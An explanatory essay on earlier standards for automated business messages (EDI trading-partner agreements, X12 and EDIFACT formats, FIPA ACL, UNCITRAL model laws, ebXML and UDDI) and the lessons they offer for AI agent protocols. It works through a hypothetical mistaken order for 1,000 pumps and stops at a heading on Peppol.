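# Earlier standards for automated message exchange and what they suggest for AI agent protocols

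## What must a standard for automated messages settle?

Automated messages are the orders, offers, requests and confirmations that computers send or accept without a person reading each one. Engineers and lawyers have written rules for them since the 1980s. Four sets of those rules are relevant to the AI agents that now send such messages: the trading-partner agreements of electronic data interchange, which are private contracts; FIPA ACL, a technical specification for an agent language; the UNCITRAL Model Law on Electronic Commerce of 1996, a template for national statutes; and the 2005 United Nations convention on electronic communications in international contracts, a treaty.

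### Who wrote the rules, and for which machines

Electronic data interchange, or EDI, is the exchange of business documents between computers in an agreed, structured format. A buyer's system writes a purchase order as a series of coded fields, and the seller's system reads those fields into its records. The formats came before the law. According to *ANSI X12*, an online introduction to the American format, the American National Standards Institute chartered a committee in 1979 to develop uniform standards for business transactions. An international format, EDIFACT, followed. ISO/TC 154's *ISO 9735 EDIFACT Application level syntax rules* reports that the International Organization for Standardization approved its syntax in 1987, after the United Nations and American proposals had converged.

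A standard format makes an order readable but not binding, so lawyers turned to contracts. A trading-partner agreement, also called an interchange agreement, is a contract that two firms sign before they exchange messages. It sets out how they will send, confirm, secure, store and rely on those messages. Several bodies offered models for firms to copy, including the American Bar Association's *Legal aspects of electronic data interchange* (1989), the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation relating to the legal aspects of electronic data interchange* (1994) and *The commercial use of interchange agreements for electronic data interchange* (1995) from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UN/ECE). UNCITRAL's *Electronic data interchange* (1991) records that these agreements generally covered only the exchange of data and left the underlying sale to a separate contract.

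The UN General Assembly created the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) in 1966 to harmonise and unify the law of international trade. It does this mainly by drafting texts for states to adopt. A model law is a text that states may copy into their own law, with changes, while a convention is a treaty that binds the states that join it. UNCITRAL took up EDI because two firms cannot agree to set aside a statute that demands signed paper, and their contract cannot settle the rights of third parties, as UNCITRAL (1999) explains in the guide to its Model Law on Electronic Commerce. The Commission adopted that law on 12 June 1996. The drafters had EDI and electronic mail chiefly in mind, but they wrote the rules for any "data message", meaning information that someone generates, sends, receives or stores by electronic or similar means, including fax and telex.

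According to UNCITRAL, the General Assembly adopted the Convention on 23 November 2005, and it entered into force on 1 March 2013. It covers contracts between parties in different states, except purchases for personal, family or household use. By then the typical machine had changed. In its guide to a later model law, UNCITRAL (2025) says its earlier work focused on two cases, supply contracts between computers linked by EDI and sales in which a person orders through a website.

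FIPA, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, came from industry. In *A guided tour to FIPA*, Leonardo Chiariglione (1997), who worked at the Italian laboratory CSELT and was one of FIPA's first directors, traces the idea to December 1995. He dates the legal founding to 5 September 1996, when five people representing five companies signed the papers in Geneva. The founders expected software agents to act for people and firms, and they picked four applications to start with: a personal assistant, travel assistance, audio-visual entertainment and broadcasting, and the management of telecommunications networks. Such agents would need an agent communication language, a standard set of message types and meanings. An earlier one, KQML, dated from 1993. FIPA's own language, FIPA ACL, went through several versions, and its message structure became a "Standard" on 3 December 2002 (FIPA, 2002).

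AI agents are the newest senders of automated messages. *A Survey of Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Ehtesham, Singh and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as autonomous software that takes in inputs, such as a user's request, and acts through outputs, such as messages or calls to other programs, to reach a goal. In current agents, a large language model usually chooses the action. An AI agent protocol is a published specification for how agents connect to tools, to each other or to merchants. Anthropic launched the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for tools in November 2024, IBM launched the Agent Communication Protocol in March 2025, and Google launched Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025. In July 2024, before these launches, UNCITRAL adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. It defines an automated system as a computer system able to act "without the necessary review or intervention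 of a natural person", and adds that the system may be deterministic or not. (The term in the 2005 Convention is "automated message system".) An EDI program from 1990 and a language-model agent both fit that definition, although the EDI program chose its order by a rule that somebody wrote, while the agent may compose an order that nobody specified.

### Six questions about one order

Suppose a buyer's computer sends a seller's computer an order for 100 pumps at $50 each. Before either firm can safely rely on that order, someone must have answered six questions.

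1. *What format does the message have?* The seller's program has to find the quantity and the price in a string of characters without confusing them. EDI standards prescribe this in detail for each type of document. FIPA took a looser approach: its specification lists thirteen fields, from the sender's name to a deadline for the reply, and makes only one of them compulsory, the type of message.

2. *What does it mean?* "100 pumps at $50" might be an order, an enquiry about price or the acceptance of an earlier offer. What a message does, as distinct from what it is about, is its communicative act, or performative; informing, requesting, proposing and refusing are examples. The subject matter needs agreement as well. Both firms must take "pump" to mean the same article, and $50 to be the price of one pump and not of a crate. A FIPA message can name the shared vocabulary, or ontology, that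 gives its terms their sense.

3. *Did it arrive?* EDI systems commonly answer with a functional acknowledgement, an automatic reply saying that a message arrived and whether its format is valid. It does not accept the content. A buyer who holds one knows that the seller's machine could read the order, and still has no promise of any pumps.

4. *Whose is it?* Attribution is the rule that decides to which person a message or a machine's action belongs. The 1996 Model Law calls the person by or for whom a message goes out the originator, and the person meant to receive it the addressee. The network company that carries the message is neither. Nor is the computer.

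5. *What happens if it is wrong?* The answer may turn on where the mistake arose. An input error is a mistake made by a person entering data into another party's automated system. An unexpected action is an output of an automated system that the party using it did not expect. Data can also change on the way between two systems that both worked properly.

6. *Who enforces the answer?* Software can enforce a rule about format on the spot, by rejecting a message it cannot read. To make somebody pay for 900 unwanted pumps takes a court, an arbitrator or a trading partner who would rather pay than lose the business. Here the kind of text matters. A trading-partner agreement binds the two firms that signed it. A model law binds no one until a legislature enacts it, and a treaty needs states to join. FIPA had still less to work with, since membership carried no duty to implement its specifications.

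Engineers can settle most of the first three questions among themselves. The other three determine who bears a loss, so a specification that covers them needs a contract or a statute behind it. The division is not clean, since the Model Law also has an article on acknowledgements. But technical and legal texts that seem to cover the same subject can address different questions. The "sender" in a FIPA message is the name of an agent, which FIPA allowed the agent to omit to remain anonymous. The "originator" in the Model Law is a person, and someone who wants to be paid for an order has to find that person, not just the program named in the sender field.

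### The order for 1,000 pumps

Now suppose that the buyer still wants 100 pumps, but the seller's system receives an order for 1,000. This could happen in three ways.

| Variant | How the figure became 1,000 | Figure that left the buyer's side |
|---|---|---|
| A | Something altered the figure in transit between the two systems | 100 |
| B | The buyer's clerk typed an extra zero into the seller's web form | 1,000 |
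| C | The buyer's own purchasing software produced the figure | 1,000 |

The buyer meant to place a $5,000 order, but the seller received one for $50,000. The $45,000 difference is the price of 900 pumps the buyer doesn't need. If the larger contract stands, the buyer owes the extra money and has to store or resell the pumps. If it doesn't, the seller may have already paid to make or buy the extra pumps and ship them. The final loss will often be less than $45,000, because the pumps can be sold to another customer, but someone has to absorb the discount and the delay.

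In all three variants the seller's records show the same correctly formed order for 1,000 pumps at $50. A format check will accept 1,000 as readily as 100, and systems that use functional acknowledgements will send one to the buyer as usual. Telling the variants apart takes evidence from outside the seller's order book. In variant A the buyer's log shows that its system sent an order for 100. In variant B the log doesn't help, and the buyer has to show what the clerk meant to type. Variant C is harder still, because no person chose a quantity for this order. The software may have applied a fixed reordering rule to a wrong stock count, or it may be an agent whose language model misread an email. The buyer can show that it needed only 100 pumps, but its system did send an order for 1,000.

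Variants A and B correspond to the two settings UNCITRAL considered in its earlier work: EDI between firms, and a person using a website. Variant C was possible then too, since a faulty program in 1990 could order too much. Agents make it more pressing because their operators cannot list in advance everything the agents might send.

### What counts as success

Whether the earlier standards succeeded depends on the measure. According to UNCITRAL, when it adopted its 2024 model law, more than 90 states had enacted the 1996 Model Law, while the 2005 Convention was in force in 18. The Convention has done poorly as a treaty, but its influence on later law extends well beyond its membership. More than 30 states had by then enacted its substantive provisions, and the 2024 model law's definition of an automated system builds on the Convention's. In a note on merging its electronic-commerce texts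 into one, UNCITRAL (2026) describes how the Convention updated parts of the 1996 Model Law as trade moved from EDI to the internet, and how the 2024 model law updated the Convention's rules on automated contracting. The same note calls the uptake of the texts uneven. Even a high number of enactments gives little information about how many firms rely on the rules or how closely each national version follows the model.

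EDIFACT has outlasted several generations of computers, and ISO/TC 154 lists retail, maritime transport and customs as communities where it is widely used. FIPA has survived as an institution. The Università di Bologna's *Standardisation Activity* records that it became a standards committee of the IEEE, the engineering association, in June 2005, but Ehtesham and colleagues judge that its language never spread far beyond academic and defence uses. Their survey places KQML and FIPA ACL at the start of a timeline that runs to the protocols of 2024 and 2025, but that order doesn't show that the earlier languages influenced the later protocols. Showing influence would require finding FIPA's solutions in the newer specifications.

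Avoided disputes may matter most to businesses, and they are the hardest thing to count. A study for the French government and a report of the American Bar Association both found that very few EDI cases had reached the courts by 1991. UNCITRAL, reporting the two findings, explained that most users traded with long-standing partners, considered lawsuits a wasteful way to settle disagreements with them, and thought the courts too unpredictable. Such firms might have stayed out of court even with a badly drafted trading-partner agreement or none at all, so the small number of cases may not be due to the agreements.

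## How did EDI partners make machine messages binding?

EDI partners combined a message format with a contract that gave each message its legal effect. The format distinguished a notice that an order had arrived from a decision to accept it.

### An order and its replies

X12, the American format, numbers its documents by type, and a purchase order is an 850. The order for 100 pumps might look like this, with invented names and numbers and a shortened opening line:

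| Line of the message | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `ISA*...*BUYERCO*...*SELLERCO*...*000000107*...~` | The outer envelope opens: sender, receiver, control number 107 |
| `GS*PO*BUYERCO*SELLERCO*19980316*0915*52*X*004010~` | A group of purchase orders opens: date, time, group number 52, version of the format |
| `ST*850*0001~` | Order 0001 in this group begins |
| `BEG*00*SA*4501**19980316~` | An original, stand-alone order, which the buyer has numbered 4501 |
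| `PO1*1*100*EA*50.00**VP*P-7~` | Item 1: 100 units at 50.00 each, seller's part number P-7 |
| `CTT*1*100~` | The order has one item, and the quantities add up to 100 |
| `SE*5*0001~` | Order 0001 ends after five lines |
| `GE*1*52~` | Group 52 ends after one document |
| `IEA*1*000000107~` | Envelope 107 ends after one group |

An asterisk separates the fields and a tilde ends each line. X12 reserves the second field after `PO1` for the quantity, so the seller's program can find it without a label. EDIFACT, the international format, works similarly but uses different punctuation. In its purchase order, ORDERS, the quantity appears as `QTY+21:100'`, where 21 is the code for an ordered quantity.

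The control numbers help partners detect lost, broken and repeated transmissions. The sender puts a number on the outer envelope which, together with the sender's identifier, identifies the transmission to the receiver. Stedi's *TA1 Interchange Acknowledgment*, a reference page on X12, recommends that both sides and any network between them use the number to keep an audit trail. The same number closes the envelope, so a program can tell when the end is missing. In EDIFACT, the opening and closing lines must carry the same reference, and the closing line must give the right count of what lies between them, according to Altova's *MapForce 2026 Enterprise Edition*, a manual for data-conversion software. Availity, an American health-care data network, stops processing a batch if its control number duplicates an earlier one, according to its *Interchange acknowledgement*. Without that check, a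 buyer whose system sent an order for 100 pumps twice could receive 200.

Once the envelope has passed, the seller's system checks the order against the format's rules and returns a functional acknowledgement, the X12 document 997. Its core would be three lines. `AK1*PO*52~` identifies the group, `AK2*850*0001~` identifies the order, and `AK5*A~` gives the result. The A stands for "accepted", which can mislead because it refers only to the format. The three lines do not repeat the quantity, so the buyer cannot tell from them how many pumps the seller's system read.

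The EDIFACT counterpart is a message called CONTRL. According to Microsoft, whose integration software generates it, a CONTRL shows that the recipient has received the transmission and found no fatal syntax errors, and that the "service segments" (the envelope lines) make sense. EDIFACT also has error codes for such replies. A firm could use code 17, which GEFEG's published list calls "No agreement", to reject a transmission that no agreement allowed it to receive.

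The seller sends its decision in a further document, the purchase order acknowledgement (855 in X12, ORDRSP in EDIFACT). The line `ACK*IA*100*EA~` in an 855 means the seller accepts the item and will supply 100 units. Other codes let the seller reject the item or change the quantity. Some firms add their own check between the format test and the business decision. The engine maker Cummins sends its suppliers an error message called APERAK when its applications find wrong data in an invoice, and does not load that invoice into its payment system. Such layering is still in use. The Swiss electricity industry's rules of December 2025, VSE's *Standardisierter Datenaustausch für den Strommarkt CH* (2025), provide for acknowledgements and error handling at three levels, starting with the file as a whole and then its structure.

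### Why the contract came first

In 1990 a seller holding these messages could not be sure that a court would enforce the sale. The American Uniform Commercial Code required a signed writing to enforce a contract for goods priced at $500 or more. The pump order came to $5,000, so a buyer that changed its mind could argue that it had signed nothing.

European firms faced similar rules. A study for the European Commission found that member states required signed paper in many areas of law, often in different ways, and that firms also had trouble proving what they had exchanged and establishing when and where a contract was formed. UNCITRAL concluded in 1985 that computer records caused fewer problems in litigation than people might have expected, and that requirements for paper and signatures were a more serious problem. But rules of evidence could still cause problems, even for careful firms.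 Since 1980, French law had accepted a copy in place of a missing original if the copy was faithful and durable, and it presumed durability where the copying irreversibly changed the storage medium. Most electronic storage still failed that test in 1991.

UNCITRAL asked governments in 1985 to review such laws. Six years later it reported a general feeling that little had happened. Norway's trade-procedures committee suggested that one reason was that the recommendation told governments their laws needed updating but didn't show them how. In the meantime, two trading partners could sign a contract.

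These contracts used what UNCITRAL calls the "definition strategy" and the "waiver strategy". Under a definition clause, the partners agree to treat an electronic message as a signed writing. Under a waiver clause, they promise not to challenge a contract because they made it electronically. The American Bar Association's *Model Electronic Data Interchange Trading Partner Agreement* of 1990 has both. Each partner adopts a code as its signature, which can be as simple as the company's name on the document. The Commercial Code allowed this because it counted a writing as signed if it bore a symbol a party had adopted to authenticate it, and it let parties vary most of its rules by agreement.

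Under Article 3 of the European Commission's 1994 model agreement, the partners waive any right to contest a contract "on the sole ground that it was effected by EDI". A buyer therefore cannot contest an order only because it was not on paper, but it can still argue mistake, fraud or anything else that would defeat a paper order. Under the same article, a contract is formed when the acceptance reaches the computer system of the party that made the offer.

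Local law determined how far such promises were binding. According to UNCITRAL, legal writers in at least one civil-law country doubted that partners could define a printout as an "original" when a statute listed the only cases in which a copy was acceptable. Partners also had to decide how to handle the general conditions of sale, which are printed on the back of a paper order form but don't fit in an EDI message. The American Bar Association offered three solutions: negotiate terms and put them in an appendix, attach both firms' printed forms, or leave the gaps to the general law. Firms that attached their forms would often find that the two sets contradicted each other, and they agreed to settle the conflict as if they had exchanged the forms on paper, so EDI did not change the old dispute between buyers and sellers over whose conditions apply.

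### Three model contracts compared

The American Bar Association wrote its model agreement for sales of goods between businesses within the United States. The European Commission meant its model to spare small and medium-sized firms the work of drafting their own agreements. In March 1995, a UN/ECE working party adopted Recommendation 26, which contains the *Model Interchange Agreement* (reproduced by the Nippon Foundation), a contract for worldwide use. Its drafters had compared more than 20 existing models and found wide differences in length and content. All three texts leave technical details to an appendix or annex, and firms could change any clause. The table shows where their rules on a single order differ.

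| Point | American Bar Association (1990) | European Commission (1994) | UN/ECE (1995) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When must the receiver acknowledge? | Promptly, unless the appendix makes an exception | On request, within one business day | Where the technical annex requires it |
| What does an acknowledgement prove? | Receipt, conclusively | No specific rule | Receipt, unless other evidence contradicts it |
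| What if a required acknowledgement does not come? | The order keeps its legal status; the receiver owes damages for any loss | The sender may treat the order as void after giving notice, or start a recovery procedure | The sender may declare the order void by giving notice |
| What if the message is faulty? | The receiver must report a garbled message, or the sender's records prevail | The receiver must inform the sender and wait for instructions | The receiver must report errors that prevent processing |
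| When does the order create a contract? | Where the appendix requires an acceptance document, not before that document arrives | When the acceptance reaches the system of the party that made the offer | When the party that made the offer receives the acceptance |

The American text is the most explicit of the three about acceptance, and its commentary gives several examples. If a seller returns a functional acknowledgement but never sends the acceptance document that the appendix calls for, there is no sale. If the seller sends neither, there is still no sale, but the seller owes the buyer for any loss that its silence caused. If a buyer holds its offer open for ten days and the seller's acceptance reaches the buyer's computer on the eleventh, the acceptance is too late, even if the seller sent it in time. Under the traditional "mailbox rule" for letters, a posted acceptance could bind both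 sides before it arrived. The American Bar Association dropped that rule for EDI because a sender could now check whether a message had arrived.

A message has "arrived" once it is accessible on the computer the recipient named for receiving messages, even if nobody looks at it. The American commentary compares this to a delivered letter in an unopened envelope, and UN/ECE likewise treats a message as received once it is accessible. A firm could thus receive, acknowledge and accept an order without any employee knowing. The American drafters warned lawyers that software could send virtually any document without direct human involvement, and advised them to settle what level of human approval each document needed.

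The texts also have opposite defaults for acknowledgements. Under the American text, a firm had to acknowledge every message that its appendix did not exempt. Under the European and UN/ECE texts, a firm had to acknowledge a message only if the contract required it or its partner asked, partly because acknowledgements cost money, as UN/ECE notes. The 1996 Model Law later gave partners without such a contract a statutory rule on acknowledgements.

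### Acknowledgements, faults, records and networks

Under Article 5 of the European agreement, if a buyer requests an acknowledgement of an order, the seller may not act on the order until it has sent one. The seller has one business day to do so, unless the annex sets another limit. The drafters at the European Commission expected firms with just-in-time deliveries to want less than a day. The American gas industry's contract form, NAESB's *Electronic Data Interchange Trading Partner Agreement* (1998), has a column for the limit in minutes.

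If no acknowledgement comes in time, the order does not lapse automatically. The buyer may treat it as void only after telling the seller, or may begin a recovery procedure if the annex contains one. The notice protects a seller whose acknowledgement was lost, since it would otherwise keep working on a void order. But the protection is incomplete, because the notice makes the order void from the end of the time limit. A seller that acknowledged on time has satisfied article 5 and may start packing pumps before the notice arrives, and the agreement has no clause on who pays for the packing.

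Firms also had to agree on what an acknowledgement meant. The European Commission listed several possible levels: the network had made the message available, the receiver's system had received it without checking it, the system had received and checked it, or the receiver had accepted it. The Commission chose the third and defined acknowledgement as a procedure in which the receiver checks both "syntax and semantics". A 997, as NAESB defines it, covers only syntax, and a CONTRL covers semantics only for the envelope. A firm that signed the European text and then answered every order with a standard CONTRL would arguably have promised more than its software delivered. The agreement does not specify how deep a semantic check should go. It might mean confirming that part P-7 exists in the catalogue, or that pumps are ordered in units rather than litres. Odette International's *Model EDI Agreement*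 (2010), written for the European car industry, defines acknowledgement in nearly the same sentence but omits the check of syntax and semantics.

To guard against tampering and damage, Article 6 requires that the partners be able to verify who sent each message and whether it arrived complete and uncorrupted. The annex can name the methods, from simple control counts to digital signatures. A receiver that finds an error must tell the sender and must not act on the message until it has instructions. If the sender resends the message, it should mark the new one as a correction, so that the seller does not treat a corrected order for 100 pumps as an additional order.

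The European Commission wanted both sides to keep the evidence. Under article 8, each partner stores a complete, chronological and unaltered record of all messages in a transaction for at least three years after it ends. Most member states already required longer, often seven or ten years. The sender keeps each message as it was sent, and the receiver keeps it as it arrived, before translating it for its own system. Translation can change the data, and a digital signature can be verified only against the format in which the message was sent. The partners must also be able to print the messages in readable form years later, so they may have to keep old software and the EDIFACT code directories of the time to prove what a code such as 21 meant. UN/ECE set no minimum period and left the matter to the annex.

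Many firms paid a network company to carry their messages and hold them in an electronic mailbox instead of connecting directly to each other. Article 11 makes a firm that hires such an intermediary liable for damage caused directly by the intermediary's mistakes. If one partner forces the other to use a particular network, the partner that insisted is liable. UN/ECE adopted a similar rule because a firm has no control over which network its partner picks or on what terms. Liability is harder to assign when both partners choose to use the same network. UN/ECE applied its rule to that case without deciding which partner pays. The American Bar Association made the sender responsible, reasoning that the sender takes the last step in putting the network to use.

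The European liability article narrowed during drafting. A December 1990 draft, quoted by UNCITRAL, made each party liable for direct damage from any failure, delay or error in sending, receiving or acting on a message. The final text omits that sentence, so the general law governs direct losses from a firm's own errors. The article still excludes indirect and consequential damages, excuses failures beyond a party's control and contains the two rules on intermediaries. The excluded damages often include lost profits, so a seller that turned away another customer to make 1,000 pumps would probably recover nothing for the lost sale under the agreement.

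### Can these clauses catch an order for 1,000 pumps?

The line `PO1*1*1000*EA*50.00**VP*P-7~` is valid X12, so the seller's 997 would be identical to its reply to an order for 100. A semantic check of the European kind would probably pass the line too, because 1,000 pumps is a meaningful quantity.

The American Bar Association considered almost exactly this case. Its clause on garbled transmissions covers messages that are unreadable or lack material data. In the commentary's example, a customer that has never ordered more than 200 pencils orders 200,000. The drafters explain that this order is not garbled, even if the seller has reason to suspect an error, because the seller can review the terms before accepting. They also did not change the law of mistake.

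The contracts help most in variant A, where something changed the figure in transit. The envelope may still pass, because an extra zero changes neither the control numbers nor the line count. But if the change affected only the item line, the total in the `CTT` line would still be 100, and a program that compared the two would detect the mismatch. So would any integrity check that covered the whole text, such as a digital signature. Article 6 of the European agreement requires the seller to have a check and to stop when it finds an error. If the seller's system missed the change, the two logs required by article 8 would differ, which would place the fault somewhere between the two systems. Article 11 then assigns the direct loss according to whose network caused it.

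The business acceptance gives the buyer another chance to catch the error. An 855 repeats the quantity, so the buyer's system can compare the seller's 1,000 with its own 100. If it doesn't do so promptly, the buyer may not discover the error until the goods arrive.

Variant B mostly falls outside these contracts, because all three models govern structured messages in an agreed format, not entries in a web form. The United Nations' *Commentary to the Model Interchange Agreement* expressly excludes faxes and unstructured electronic mail. Such a contract could cover a clerk's typing error if the clerk made it in the buyer's own system, which then sent an ordinary 850. To the seller, that order would look like one from variant C.

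In variant C the buyer's own software produced the figure, so every technical safeguard works in the seller's favour. Nobody altered the message, both logs contain 1,000, and under the American text the buyer's signature code is enough to show that the order came from the buyer. The 855 matches the order, so comparing the two doesn't help. The buyer would have to check the 855 against something outside the exchange, such as its stock records or the judgement of a person who knows how many pumps the factory needs.

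The acceptance step also protects the buyer less than the pencil example suggests. It lets the seller refuse an odd order, but a seller with a full warehouse may be glad to accept it. Under the American text, the buyer can withdraw its order until the acceptance reaches the buyer's computer, but there is almost no time to do so if the seller's software replies within seconds. UNCITRAL warned of this danger in 1991, saying that automation made it more likely that neither side would notice a mistaken message until they had acted on the contract.

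A South African draft from the same year, which UNCITRAL also quotes, addressed the problem more directly. The sender bore the risk of a faulty transmission and was responsible for the accuracy of its message. But it was not liable for the consequences if the error was "reasonably obvious" and the recipient should have detected it, or if the partners had not followed the agreed verification procedures. Under that clause, a buyer that had ordered 100 pumps every month for three years would have a fair argument, but one whose orders ranged from 20 to 800 would have a poor one. It is also unclear to whom the error must be obvious. A sales clerk might have wondered about the tenfold jump, but a program would compare the order with past ones only if someone had programmed it to.

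Partners could remove much of this doubt by agreeing on a numerical limit. The American Bar Association observed that firms trading electronically can efficiently check whether an order falls outside limits they have negotiated. If the appendix required a named employee of the buyer to confirm any order above 300 pumps before it took effect, the seller's program could hold back the 1,000 pumps in variants A and C without judging whether the order was reasonable.

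## How did EDI spread, and could it connect strangers?

EDI spread mainly among firms that traded often with the same partners, usually because a large buyer saved money by using it and required its suppliers to join. Frequent trade made it worthwhile for these firms to sign an agreement and test their systems before the first order. Three later projects, ebXML, UDDI and Peppol, were meant to connect firms that had not dealt with each other before. Only Peppol, which had government support, has come close to covering all the firms in a country.

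### A few firms, a large share of sales

In 2022, firms in the European Union earned 11.2% of their turnover from "EDI-type" sales, in which the order arrives as an automated message, and 6.7% from orders through websites and apps, according to Eurostat's *E-commerce statistics* (2024). *Marketplace Usage Across the EU* (Calviño, 2026) cites Eurostat figures for 2024 of 11.07% from EDI and 8.39% from the web. EDI's lead shrank from 4.5 to 2.7 percentage points in two years, almost entirely because the web's share grew.

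Far fewer firms sell through EDI than through websites and apps. In 2024, 2.9% of firms took electronic orders only by EDI and another 2.7% used both channels. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) rounds the EDI total to 6%, compared with 21% for websites and apps.

The difference between the two measures comes largely from firm size. In the 2022 data, 20.8% of small firms (10 to 49 people) sold electronically and 19.6% of those used EDI, so roughly 4% of all small firms sold through EDI. The same calculation gives about 12% for medium-sized firms (50 to 249 people). Large firms earned 15.2% of their turnover from EDI, roughly twice what they earned from web orders, while small firms earned only 8.1% from the two channels together. In the newest data, which don't separate EDI from other electronic sales, 48% of large firms sold electronically, compared with 23% of small and medium-sized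 ones.

Manufacturers use EDI most. Of those that sold electronically in 2022, 48.2% received EDI orders, compared with 7.3% of hotels and other accommodation firms. The pattern was similar in Ireland in 2025, where 21.6% of manufacturers, 10.1% of service firms and 3.3% of construction firms made sales through EDI, according to *E-Commerce* from the Central Statistics Office (CSO).

The EU survey covers only firms with at least ten people, and Eurostat's *Recent developments in measuring e-commerce in the EU survey on ICT usage* (2025) cautions that the monetary values are estimates, partly because respondents estimate some of the details. The slight fall in EDI's share between 2022 and 2024 therefore means little. The figures also don't show how many of these firms had signed a trading-partner agreement.

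### Who saved money, and who had to join

By 1990 EDI had spread well beyond its first users. INPUT's *The Electronic Data Interchange Market, 1990-1995* (1990), a market study of 35 industries, treats manufacturing, distribution and transportation as the mainstream of EDI use and also describes uses in advertising, education and government.

The best-known estimate of EDI's savings is for the carmaker Chrysler. Mukhopadhyay, Kekre and Kalathur (1995), in *Business Value of Information Technology*, analysed about a decade of performance data from Chrysler's assembly centres. To account for differences between plants and changes over time, they controlled for production volume, vehicle mix, parts complexity, car model and engineering changes. They estimated that better exchange of information with suppliers saved about $60 per vehicle. Savings from preparing and sending documents electronically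 brought the estimated total to over $100 per vehicle, or $220 million a year for the company.

More than half of the benefit, then, came from something other than cheaper paperwork. A plant that knows which parts are on the way can keep fewer in stock and pay for fewer urgent deliveries. University of Houston's *Chrysler in the 1990's*, a set of teaching slides, reports that the plants cut their stock from five days' worth to 48 hours' worth. But Chrysler was also running just-in-time deliveries, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement EDI would have produced alone. The $220 million also covers only Chrysler's saving, not what its suppliers gained or spent.

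The suppliers had little choice about adopting EDI. By 1989 Chrysler required X12 messages between its assembly operations and its outside suppliers of materials, according to another University of Houston slide, *Implementing EDI under Suspicions of Coercion*. In the early 1990s the company had 1,600 such suppliers and exchanged some 17 million EDI transactions a year with them. That averages more than 10,000 per supplier, enough to justify software and training for many of them, though small suppliers had much less traffic.

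A Deloitte & Touche survey of the grocery trade helps explain why those firms held back. Retailers had the largest labour savings from EDI, while suppliers that sold to them directly saved about $18 per transaction, Supermarket News reported. At that rate, a supplier with 10,000 transactions a year would save $180,000, and one with 50 would save $900. Both need software to translate the messages, someone to run it, and a round of tests with the customer. The small supplier may reasonably decide that EDI isn't worth the trouble unless a customer requires it.

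Some small suppliers could have gained more if the whole chain had joined. The Automotive Industry Action Group, an American industry body, organised a pilot with Ford, Chrysler, General Motors, the seat maker Johnson Controls and twelve suppliers from four tiers of the seat business. Before the pilot, a carmaker's production schedule took more than a month to reach the bottom tier. With linked systems it took 11 to 13 days, according to Just Auto's *Fully integrated supply chain management*, and the participants turned over their stock 17 to 24% faster. These are the organisers' own results from a small group, but they suggest an obstacle that cheap software would not remove. A fourth-tier supplier gets the schedule early only if the firms above it pass it on, and it cannot make them do so.

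Industry bodies made EDI easier to adopt by narrowing the standards. X12 and EDIFACT serve many industries, so their order formats contain far more optional fields and codes than any one industry needs. Two firms can each produce a valid purchase order that the other's software can't process, because one puts the part number where the other expects a delivery code. An industry body can prevent such mismatches among its members by publishing a subset of the standard that specifies which fields to use and what to put in them. A supplier that sells to both carmakers and supermarkets may still need to support two subsets.

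Private networks carried the messages, so a firm with 30 partners didn't have to maintain 30 connections, each with its own hours and technical settings. But two firms on the same network still had to agree on documents, codes, tests and legal terms before they could trade.

### Half a million agreements

The number of possible agreements grows much faster than the number of firms. Among *n* firms there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, or 499,500 for 1,000 firms. If each pair needed one day of testing, each firm would spend 999 days testing with the other 999, or about four working years.

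No real market needs every pair. The table compares the full set with more plausible arrangements for the same 1,000 firms.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm signs with every other | 1,000 × 999 / 2 | 499,500 |
| 50 buyers each sign with 950 suppliers | 50 × 950 | 47,500 |
| One buyer signs with 999 suppliers | 1 × 999 | 999 |
| Every firm signs one shared rulebook | 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 |
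| Every firm hires one of 20 service providers, and the providers sign the rulebook | 1,000 + 20 | 1,020 |

When a single dominant buyer trades with its own suppliers, bilateral EDI requires no more agreements than a shared rulebook would. This helps to explain why bilateral EDI suited Chrysler, which could also dictate the terms. The burden rises when suppliers serve many buyers. In the second row, each supplier has 50 agreements to sign and 50 sets of tests to pass, and a new buyer adds 950 agreements to the total, compared with one under a shared rulebook.

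The saving applies only to terms that can be the same for everyone, such as a message format, a test procedure and a rule on acknowledgements. Firms will still want to negotiate prices, and a seller will want to know whether a particular buyer pays its bills.

### Profiles and public directories

ebXML, which the standards consortium OASIS and the United Nations body UN/CEFACT began in 1999, tried to automate the technical part of the bilateral agreement. A firm would publish a profile, a machine-readable file that listed the business processes it supported, the ways it could send and receive messages and the security it required. Software could then compare two profiles and draft an agreement from the overlap. If the buyer could send orders by web connection or by email and the seller accepted only web connections, the draft would specify the web.

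Such a comparison can replace days of correspondence between technicians, but only if both firms have described the same process in the same terms. Even when the profiles match, the seller has no evidence that the buyer exists, has authority to order or can pay for 100 pumps. Part of ebXML is still in use, because AS4, the message transport that Peppol uses, builds on ebXML's messaging specification.

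Before two firms can compare profiles, one has to find the other. UDDI (Universal Description, Discovery and Integration) was a specification for directories of web services, which are programs that other firms' software can call over the internet. IBM, Microsoft and others ran linked copies of a free public directory. When the directory opened, eWeek's *Web Services Registry Open for Business* compared it to the yellow pages. A firm could register its services there, and a potential customer's software could look up what they did and how to call them.

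IBM, Microsoft and SAP closed the public UDDI directory in January 2006. In a joint explanation, reproduced in OASIS's *UDDI Business Registry Shutdown and Transition*, they wrote that its main goal had been to prove that the specification worked across different companies' systems, and that it had "met and far exceeded" that goal. The directory had run for five years and held over 50,000 entries, and it did succeed as a technical demonstration. But Computerwoche's *Microsoft, IBM, SAP discontinue UDDI registry effort* noted that people had long questioned UDDI's success, and the entries were grounds for doubt. In a 2004 message to a UDDI mailing list, OASIS's *Production UDDI?*, a participant warned that users could not trust the data because many people had published what looked like test entries while learning to use web services.

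The trouble was partly technical. In Redmond Channel Partner's *Enterprises Not Ready for UDDI* (2002), the analyst Uttam Narsu complained that the first version of UDDI barely supported WSDL, the language in which firms described their web services, and did not provide for separate public and private directories. Later versions improved on this, but the public directory still deteriorated. Microsoft's *Shutdown of UDDI Public Registry* (2005), a blog post, blamed the way its operators ran it. Anyone could publish an entry, and because the directory had no direct funding, nobody checked the entries or removed the bad ones.

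Companies kept using UDDI for directories of their internal services. This fits the blog post's explanation, because a company knows who wrote each entry and can tell that person to correct it. In an open directory of web services or AI agents, nobody has that authority unless someone creates and pays for it. The post speculated that future public directories would charge fees and guarantee the quality of their listings.

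### Peppol's shared rulebook

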